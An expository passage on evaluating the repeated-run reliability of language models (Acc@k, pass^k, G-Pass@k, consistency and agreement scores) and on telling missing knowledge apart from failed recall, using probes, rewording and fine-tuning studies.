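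In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a simpler kind of task, running 16 models five times on 100 recent programming problems. Acc@1 and pass^5 correlated at 0.985 across models and prompts, so accuracy alone gives a good idea of the overall ranking. But the gap between the two scores varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an Acc@1 of 53.8% and a pass^5 of 36%. Qwen-Turbo's scores were closer, at 34.4% and 32%, because it rarely had mixed results on the same problem. It must have failed at least 56 of the 100 problems in all five runs.

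### When failure is stable

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) gave 13 agents 97 tasks based on industrial quality control, with three attempts at each. Acc@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. In 18 of the tasks, an early check shows that the usual next analysis would be invalid, so the agent has to switch to another. Eight agents each failed all 54 attempts at these tasks.

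Correctness was perfectly stable for these eight agents, so their any-attempt gain was zero. If the attempts were independent, their average q on these tasks was probably below about 5%. Many of the failures also followed the same pattern. In 216 of the 234 first attempts by all 13 agents, the agent calculated how well a process met its specifications after a check had shown the process was too unstable for that calculation.

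Running a forbidden calculation counted as a failure even if the agent left the result out of its report. Experts reviewed 32 failures on decisions to stop or switch and found that in 15 of them, the report omitted the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative.

A stable failure may also depend on the prompt. When the instructions said that stopping for a good reason counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions to stop or switch rose from 23% to 79%. Its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%, so part of the improvement came from stopping more often in general.

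### Requiring some or most responses to be correct

One success out of k is a low bar, and k out of k is a high one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed a score called G-Pass@k that covers the range between them. It has a threshold τ, the share of the k responses that must be correct:

G-Pass@k = average over the questions of P(at least τk of k responses are correct)

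To estimate this for one question, add up the subsets with enough correct responses:

G-Pass@k estimate = Σ C(c, j) · C(n−c, k−j)/C(n, k), for every j from τk (rounded up) to k

The table applies this to the steady and variable models with k = 4.

| Correct responses required | τ | Steady | Variable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 (Acc@4) | 0.25 | 68% | 98% |
| At least 2 | 0.5 | 60% | 82.7% |
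| At least 3 (strict majority) | 0.75 | 60% | 47.3% |
| All 4 (pass^4) | 1 | 52% | 12% |
| Average | | 60% | 60% |

Any threshold above zero and up to 1/k gives Acc@k, and a threshold of 1 gives pass^k. The average score over the k thresholds (1/k, 2/k, ..., 1) equals Acc@1, because a sample with three correct responses, for example, meets exactly three of them. Two models with the same Acc@1 therefore have the same average, but the more stable model's scores fall less as the threshold rises.

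Liu and colleagues also define a summary score, mG-Pass@k, that averages G-Pass@k over only the thresholds above one half. With k = 4, it is 56% for the steady model and 29.7% for the variable one.

Tests on hard maths problems used k = 16 and 48 responses per problem. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-72B scored 51.7% and Mistral-Large scored 41.6%. When all 16 responses had to be correct, Mistral-Large scored higher, with 32.9% against 29.0% for Qwen2.5-72B.

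A related score is the share of questions with q above some level, such as 0.9. It is easy to interpret as the share of questions on which a user can rely on the model to that degree. G-Pass@k with τ set to the same level approaches this share as k grows. In the example, the steady model has an observed success rate of at least 90% on three of the five questions, and the variable model on none.

But the observed rate can be misleading. After 20 correct responses out of 20, the 95% lower limit on q is still only 86%. If q is 86%, the chance of 100 correct responses in a row is about one in 3 million. Showing that q is at least 99% on a single question takes 299 correct responses in a row. Most evaluations sample each question far fewer times, so they can't establish the stability that heavy use requires.

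### Ratios and consistency scores

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures stability by dividing pass^k by Acc@k. The ratio is the proportion of questions solved at least once in k attempts that the model solves in all k. With k = 4, it is 52/68 (76%) for the steady model and 12/98 (12%) for the variable one.

Sequent-Prover is a family of models that write problems in formal logic and check them with a solver. The researchers tested the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, on 7,254 problems before and after further training.

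| | Acc@1 | Acc@4 | pass^4 | pass^4/Acc@4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% | 0.661 |
| After | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% | 0.919 |

This is a large practical improvement, but the ratio would have risen with accuracy anyway. If q were the same on every problem, the ratio would be 0.54 at the first accuracy and 0.89 at the second. The share of the variance due to differences between problems, ρ, corrects for accuracy. Calculated from the published Acc@1 and Acc@2, ρ was about 0.29 before training and 0.24 afterwards. The trained model fails much less often, but its remaining failures are no more concentrated on particular problems than before.

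The ratio also leaves out questions that the model never solves. A model that always solves 10% of the questions and never solves the rest has a perfect ratio of 1.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a score that treats steady success and steady failure alike. For each task, let p be the share of runs that succeed. Then

Outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks

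A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady model scores 0.86 and the variable one 0.12. With few runs, the score is too high on average. For example, with five runs, a task with q = 0.5 contributes an average of 0.2 instead of 0.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it. Outcome consistency was low throughout, and recent models were more accurate but not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

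Part of that result could come from the formula. An agent with q = 0.1 on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.64, while an agent with q = 0.6 on every task has one of 0.04. The second agent is far more useful, but the first scores higher because it fails nearly every time. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy.

Mistakes in the benchmark can also look like stable failure. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. If the expected result is wrong, an agent can do the task correctly every time and never get credit.

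### Agreement without an answer key

All the scores so far depend on knowing which responses are correct. Several others measure answer stability, which requires only a way to tell whether two answers are the same.

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two responses to the same question give the same answer. It uses the formula that Althoubi applied to wrong responses, but includes correct responses too.

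Fleiss' kappa adjusts the average pairwise agreement for chance:

κ = (agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all responses across the benchmark. Kappa suits tasks where every question has the same answer options, such as yes and no. Kappa can be low even when responses nearly always match. If 95% of all answers are "yes", the expected agreement is 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.05.

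The share of questions with unanimous responses is the simplest of these measures, but it depends on the number of responses. If one answer has a probability of 95%, five responses will all give it 77% of the time, and 20 responses will do so 36% of the time.

Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. With p(a) for the share of responses that give answer a,

Entropy = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

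The entropy of the answers is zero if they all match. For four responses, it is 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers and 2 bits if they all differ. Entropy estimates from a few responses tend to be too low, because rare answers may not appear.

The next table compares three invented models on four questions whose correct answers are A, B, C and D. Each model answers every question four times.

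| | Always right | Repeats its mistakes | Varies its mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 (A) | A, A, A, A | A, A, A, A | A, A, A, A |
| Question 2 (B) | B, B, B, B | B, B, B, B | B, B, B, B |
| Question 3 (C) | C, C, C, C | A, A, A, A | A, A, B, D |
| Question 4 (D) | D, D, D, D | B, B, B, B | A, B, B, C |
| Acc@1, Acc@4 and pass^4 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Pairwise agreement | 100% | 100% | 58% |
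| Fleiss' kappa | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Unanimous questions | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Average entropy | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.75 bits |

The first two models score the same on all four agreement measures, although one model gets half of the questions wrong. High agreement on wrong answers also occurs in practice, as with the small models on GPQA Diamond.

The second and third models have identical correctness scores, but the difference between them matters to a user who asks each question twice and compares the answers. On the two questions that the third model gets wrong, its answers disagree five times out of six, which warns the user that something may be wrong. A user of the second model never sees such a disagreement.

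Combining both kinds of score separates the two cases. If the software groups all correct forms of an answer together,

Pairwise agreement = pass^2 + share of pairs that repeat the same wrong answer

The model that repeats its mistakes has 100% agreement, with 50 points from pairs of correct answers and 50 from repeated errors. Repeated errors contribute only 8 points to the agreement score of the model that varies its mistakes.

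### Scores to report together

Evaluators can calculate all of the following from one set of stored responses.

| Score | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| Acc@1, averaged over all responses | How often a single response is right |
| Acc@k | How often at least one response is right, for uses where something can pick it out |
| pass^k at the same k | How often all k responses are right, for uses where each one matters |
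| Number of questions with all, some and no responses correct | Whether a middling Acc@1 comes from unstable results or from a mixture of stable successes and stable failures |
| Pairwise agreement and pass^2 | How often answers match, and how much of that agreement is repeated error |

The number of responses per question should appear next to these scores, because a question with mixed results in 20 responses can easily look stable in three. Each score also needs a confidence interval from resampling whole questions. If k is meant to represent real use, it should match the number of times the model has to succeed in a row. An evaluator with fewer than k responses per question cannot estimate pass^k without an assumption about how q is distributed near 1.

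## Does a small gain mean the model lacks the knowledge?

The second step of the inference sorts errors by what happens on other attempts. If a model fails a question once but answers it correctly on another try, it has the knowledge and expresses it unreliably. If it fails on every try, the knowledge is missing. The error rate then splits into two parts:

1 − Acc@1 = (Acc@k − Acc@1) + (1 − Acc@k)

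The error rate on a single attempt always equals the any-attempt gain plus the error that remains after k attempts, but the gain may not measure poorly expressed knowledge, and the remaining error may not measure missing knowledge. If they did, Claude-3.5-Sonnet's 19.1% error rate on *SafeLawBench* would consist of 0.8 points of poor expression and 18.3 points of missing legal knowledge.

### Grading facts by repeated sampling

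Some of the best support for these labels comes from SliCK, a method for grading how well a model knows a fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2, a Google model, short factual questions, repeating each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set they collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on other facts and tested it again.

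| Grade | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of facts | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers right | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers right | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer right, but at least one sampled answer right | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% | 1.8% |

The last column is for training data with a natural mixture of grades. With other mixtures, accuracy on Unknown facts never exceeded 3.2%, even after much longer training. When the training data included Unknown facts, the model learned them far more slowly than the rest, as expected if they were new to it.

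When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts, each with a different set of examples, accuracy on the facts graded Unknown was higher, so the shorter test had wrongly graded some facts as Unknown. Most repeated-sampling evaluations use only one prompt.

SliCK's grades predict future answers well, at least for this one model. But the test after fine-tuning used a similar short question. If a model has stored a fact that such questions don't bring up, it will answer wrongly both before and after fine-tuning. The result therefore shows that the failures last, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the facts.

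Researchers still use the grades, mainly the highest and lowest. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained small open models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested them on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the Unknown facts. Penalising the models for moving away from their earlier output probabilities reduced the fall to about 2 points.

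A model can therefore fail consistently on facts it used to recall every time. Limited capacity is an unlikely cause. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model facts about random identifiers, it forgot almost nothing even after a million of them, while facts about invented but realistic names did cause forgetting. Accuracy alone cannot show whether training erased the old facts or made them harder to retrieve.

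### Answers that 1,000 samples never contain

To find out whether a model has information it never expresses, researchers need a test that doesn't rely on the model producing the answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) built one in *Inside-Out*. They gave three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, roughly 1,700 questions about who someone married, who made a product, which label an artist recorded for and who wrote a book. Each model answered every question 1,000 times at temperature 1, plus once with greedy decoding.

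| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One of the samples at random | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer | 22.0% |
| Highest score from an internal probe | 23.7% |
| Highest score from the probe, with the true answer added to the candidates | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

On the other 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. SliCK, with 170 answers, would very probably have graded these facts Unknown.

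The probe in the table is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. The model processes a question together with a candidate answer, which produces a long list of numbers, h. The probe turns them into a probability that the answer is correct:

Score = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The training data came from about 2,000 questions, most of which the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. Each question supplied a correct answer and a wrong one that the model had sampled. The researchers kept the test facts out of this data so the probe could not memorise them.

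They measured knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58 bus. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma would generate them got three pairs right, and the probe got all eight. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

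On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though none of the model's samples was correct. The share was 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%. For these facts, failure on every attempt did not mean the model had no relevant information.

Luck could explain part of this, but probably not all of it. If a question has m wrong candidates, a random ranking puts the true answer first with probability 1/(m + 1). Since 9% of all questions is about 16% of those with no correct sample, a random ranking would do as well if each question had about five wrong candidates. A thousand samples on questions this hard probably contain many more. The probe also couldn't have succeeded just by preferring answers the model was likely to give, because the true answer was so unlikely that it never appeared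 in the samples.

A high rank shows that the model can recognise an answer when someone supplies it, which is easier than recalling it. The probe might also pick up partial knowledge, such as an author's nationality, that makes one candidate more plausible than the rest. A low rank shows even less, because a simple linear classifier may miss information the model stores in a more complicated form. The 9% is therefore evidence that hidden knowledge exists, but it doesn't measure how much there is.

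The gap also varied by model. On average, the probe measured 57% more knowledge than the best output-based score for Gemma, but only 14% more for Llama. That output-based score came from asking the model whether a proposed answer was true and taking the probability of "True". It beat the probability of generating the answer in every setting, and it needs no access to the model's internal state.

### Stored facts that a question does not bring up

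In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for stored facts using only a model's answers, so they could test closed commercial models. The title contrasts facts that a model never stored with facts that it stored but cannot recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and collected eight responses per question from 13 models.

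To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point just before the answer. For example, a passage about the Scottish band Love and Money names three founding members and stops before the bassist's name. The model either continued the text or answered a direct question placed after it. The researchers counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses were right in either format. They turned off thinking (reasoning before the answer) so that the model could not work out the fact from other facts.

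The recall test left out the passage. Two questions asked for the bassist who helped form the band, and two reverse questions asked for the band he helped form. The model had to get more than half of its responses right on each of the four questions. The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled without thinking |
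| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The rows add up to slightly less than 100% because a few facts failed the encoding test but passed the recall test with thinking. The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all facts (25% to 33% according to the paper's introduction). Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had each encoded at least three-quarters of the facts they could not recall even with thinking.

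Less popular facts showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. But without thinking, it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-viewed pages.

The definitions account for part of the gap between storage and recall, because encoding requires only one success while recall requires four. GPT-5 recalled about 65% of its encoded facts when all four questions counted, but 83% when only the two direct questions did. The reverse questions have a different answer (the band instead of the bassist), so a model that fails them may still be able to produce the name it gave in the encoding test. Ordinary benchmarks include each question in only one direction, so the shortfall would be about half as large on them.

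The passage might also help a strong model guess. The researchers filtered out facts that seemed easy to guess, and the smallest Gemma could complete only about one in seven, so the passages do not simply give the answers away. Still, models may have used the context to guess some of the facts counted as encoded.

Models recalled fewer answers to reverse questions than to direct ones, but when the questions were multiple-choice, they recognised the right option about as often or more often. This suggests that they had stored the link between the two names but could not always recall it in both directions.

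### Availability and robustness

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled. This could happen without better recall if thinking only made answers more varied, so that a right one turned up more often by chance. Calderon and colleagues separated the two explanations by plotting, for each share p, how many questions the model answers correctly at least that share of the time.

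Their formula estimates the number of correct answers in a repeat of the eight attempts. If k of the eight responses were correct, it uses a binomial distribution with success probability k/8 and counts the question when

P(at least 8p of 8 responses are correct) > 0.5

With eight gradable responses, a question passes exactly when at least 8p of them were correct, so the curve is G-Pass@8 from the last section. The left end of the curve shows availability, because one correct response is enough there, and the right end shows robustness, because all or nearly all responses must be correct.

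The next table uses two invented questions to show how the ends of the curve respond.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | At least 1 of 8 correct | At least 7 of 8 correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without thinking | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 50% | 50% |
| Thinking only varies the answers | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Thinking improves recall | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% |

More variety helps on the first question but hurts on the second, so it can raise availability but not robustness. In the Gemini and GPT-5 models trained to think, thinking raised the whole curve, so variety can't be the main explanation. In three Gemma 3 models, which were only told to reason step by step, availability rose and robustness fell, which is what more variety alone would produce. GPT-4.1, given the same instruction, improved slightly at both ends of the curve.

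Thinking could also help a model infer an answer from other facts instead of recalling it. Better recall seems the more likely explanation, because thinking recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that were not encoded, and the questions needed no chain of reasoning. But the experiment does not rule out inference. Encoded facts are probably easier in other ways too, and a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

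The left end of the curve is the most relevant part for interpreting a small any-attempt gain. Thinking raised this end of the curve in all 12 models plotted, so the models could answer some questions they had failed in all eight direct attempts. An evaluator who sampled only direct answers would have concluded that the models lacked those facts. The study's overall rate of recall failure is weaker evidence of stable failure, because it also counts questions with four correct responses out of eight.

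### Voting on factual questions

If a model knows a fact but its reasoning sometimes leads it to a wrong answer, majority voting should help. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?* They divided MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, into reasoning and knowledge subjects, mainly by whether the questions contained an equals sign. GPT-4o reasoned step by step before each answer.

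| Subjects | One response | Vote of 5 | Vote of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 90.38% | 91.32% | 91.94% |
| Knowledge | 87.12% | 87.85% | 88.04% |

The gains on knowledge subjects were statistically significant but small: 0.73 points at five times the cost and 0.92 points at 20 times the cost. In one example, GPT-4o placed a "situation analysis" in different stages of project planning on different attempts, each time with a plausible justification. Voting can discard the less common answer.

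GPT-4o may have had the knowledge needed for some of the remaining 12% of these questions. A small overall gain from voting can hide large gains and losses on individual questions, and the study does not report how often at least one response was right. The knowledge subjects also include statistics, law and moral scenarios, which need more than recall. Some of the answer keys are also wrong, and Hoshino and colleagues cite an earlier finding that more than 9% of MMLU questions contain errors. Such errors could account for much of the 12%, but the 9% cannot simply be subtracted from it, because the 9% covers all subjects and a model may agree with a faulty key.

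### Asking in other words

Rewording a question is an easy way to look for knowledge that a single prompt misses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wording, instructions and decoding settings, without adding hints. The table shows the results for ten rewordings.

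| Instructions | Right under some condition | Never right, but admitted uncertainty at least once | Never right and always confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| One version also allowed "I don't know" | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Most of the errors were not fixed properties of the model. The second row also shows that a model can often indicate that it lacks an answer, if the instructions allow it. An evaluation that always requires an answer records those cases as confident mistakes.

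The labels were fairly stable after about ten rewordings, but more rewordings still moved some questions from never right to sometimes right. Questions can't move back, because a later failure doesn't undo an earlier success. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of questions that were never right as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge.

The 62% may also overstate what the models know. Ten rewordings, three instructions and five decoding settings make 150 combinations. If a model had a 2% chance of guessing the answer under each, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once 95% of the time. The models did better than 2% on the typical recovered question, where Gemma answered 17% of 30 rewordings correctly and Llama 13%. But a fair test of rewording would also give the models the same number of attempts at the original question, since some of the recovered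 questions may have needed only more attempts.

This study's results are compatible with those of Calderon and colleagues, who found no significant effect of phrasing in any of 104 statistical tests. Their tests compared overall performance under two phrasings, and gains on some facts can cancel losses on others. Rewording can therefore matter for individual questions even when it makes no difference to a benchmark score.

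### Estimating what a model has not yet said

Ecologists use the number of species they have seen only once or twice to estimate how many they have missed. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked each model 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference sources, and counted how many theorems appeared once, twice and so on.

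Suppose a theorem appears on average λ times in a batch of answers, following a Poisson distribution. The chance that it is absent from one batch but present in a second of the same size is

e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λ)) = P(1) − P(2) + P(3) − …

where P(s) is the chance that it appears exactly s times in a batch. Adding this up over all theorems gives an estimate that needs only the counts:

New theorems expected in the second batch = n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − …

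Here n₁ is the number of theorems seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on. If 100 theorems appear once, 40 twice, 15 three times and none more often, a second batch of the same size should add about 75 new theorems. For a batch t times as large, the term for s appearances is multiplied by t^s. This makes the estimate very unstable, so the researchers used a version that shrinks the later terms.

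GPT-4o named 702 distinct theorems, and the method estimated that it would name 1,189 if sampling continued for another 100 times as long. GPT-3.5 named 868, but its estimated total was only 1,064. More of GPT-4o's knowledge seemed to be in answers it gave very rarely. We could learn little about such answers from a small gain over the next few attempts.

The estimated totals may be unreliable. The estimates matched held-out data for batches up to three times as large, but the published totals extrapolate to 100 times. They also depend on how varied a model's lists are. Llama's 3-billion-parameter model had an estimated total of 1,331, higher than GPT-4o's, although it is unlikely to know more mathematics. The paper's headline claim is that models express only 20% to 50% of their estimated knowledge, but on theorems seven of the nine models had already named 59% or more of their estimated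 totals.

Li and colleagues also note that naming a theorem is not the same as understanding it. The method can count only answers that would eventually appear under the same prompt, so it misses facts that the model would produce only with a different question or some thinking.

### When a rare right answer is a guess

Counting every occasional correct answer as knowledge is the opposite error. One of SliCK's examples of a WeaklyKnown fact is the occupation of Scott McGrew, a journalist. PaLM 2's greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and its samples included "musician" and "journalist". The model may have known something about him, or it may have been guessing common occupations. An answer with a 1% chance per sample will appear at least once in 160 samples about 80% of the time.

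Accuracy after fine-tuning also suggests that the model's correct answers on many WeaklyKnown facts were guesses or very faint memories. The model got only 14% of those facts right, even though fine-tuning had taught it to answer this kind of question. In the *Inside-Out* experiments, always picking a correct sample when there was one would have given 44.3% accuracy, but the probe reached only 23.7%. *Inside-Out* suggests that some of the correct samples the probe missed could have been guesses.

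Giving a model credit for its next-best words can exaggerate its knowledge even more. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, counted a fact as stored if the correct answer appeared among the k most probable tokens. For Llama 3-8B on one set of facts, the score rose from 17.2% with one token to 57.9% with five. But a token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive letters with the answer, so "the" would match "Netherlands".

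In a more convincing test from the same study, Tao and colleagues blocked the reply "unsure", which the prompt had allowed. On the most popular facts, this raised Llama 3-8B's accuracy from 9.8% to 13.6% and Llama 3-70B's from 11.2% to 23.0%. The models had therefore replied "unsure" to some questions they could answer correctly, but for the smaller model the gain was about a tenth of the 41-point increase from counting five tokens.

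A control question can help identify guesses. The evaluator asks about an invented person with a similar name and records how often the model answers "journalist". If the model gives that answer as often as it did for Scott McGrew, its correct answers about him are not evidence that it knew his occupation. The list of common answers that Yona and colleagues used serves the same purpose for a whole benchmark.

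### Four causes of stable failure

A model may fail a question every time because it lacks a fact, cannot recall it, or reasons badly, or because the answer key is wrong. Repeating the same prompt cannot distinguish these causes, since any of them can lead to every attempt being marked wrong, but each has its own follow-up test.

| Cause | Follow-up test | Result that points to this cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
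| Wrong answer key | Check the question and answer against independent sources | The key is wrong, or more than one answer is acceptable |
| Failed recall | Ask in other words, allow thinking, or give the source passage without the answer | The model produces the answer reliably |
| Missing fact | Run the recall tests, then state the fact in the prompt | The model fails the recall tests but succeeds once it has the fact |
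| Faulty reasoning | Ask for each fact separately, then supply all of them with the original question | The model knows the facts but still combines them wrongly |

Checking the answer key should come first, because an error there makes the other tests meaningless. Calderon and colleagues reviewed 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed at least one question, with and without thinking, and removed 43 (18%) as faulty. Among 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, they found three errors. Shared failure by several strong models is therefore a useful sign of a bad question, although most of the questions reviewed were sound.

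Missing knowledge is the hardest cause to prove, because another prompt might still bring out the fact. If the model also fails in the context of the source passage, on multiple-choice questions and with thinking, that is much stronger evidence than eight wrong answers. The evaluator can then check that the model can use the fact by stating it in the prompt, which is more reliable than using a search to supply it. Kim and colleagues found that methods which retrieve outside information corrected only about 20% of the answers that no rewording had fixed, but the retrieved text may not have contained the needed fact.

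Faulty reasoning arises only on questions that require combining several facts. Suppose a model always picks the wrong author when asked which of two is older. If it gives both birth years correctly when asked for them separately, it has the knowledge but fails to compare the dates. Many of the wrong plans that won votes in the disaster-planning study were similar failures, because the prompts listed the available tools and so the model already had that information.

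These causes can overlap. A model may fail to recall one fact and then reason badly from the others, so fixing one problem may not produce the right answer. The follow-up tests also need a comparison group, because the model will later answer some questions correctly by chance, even after failing them eight times. Asking the original question again, as many times as the new version, shows how many of the recoveries came from the change.
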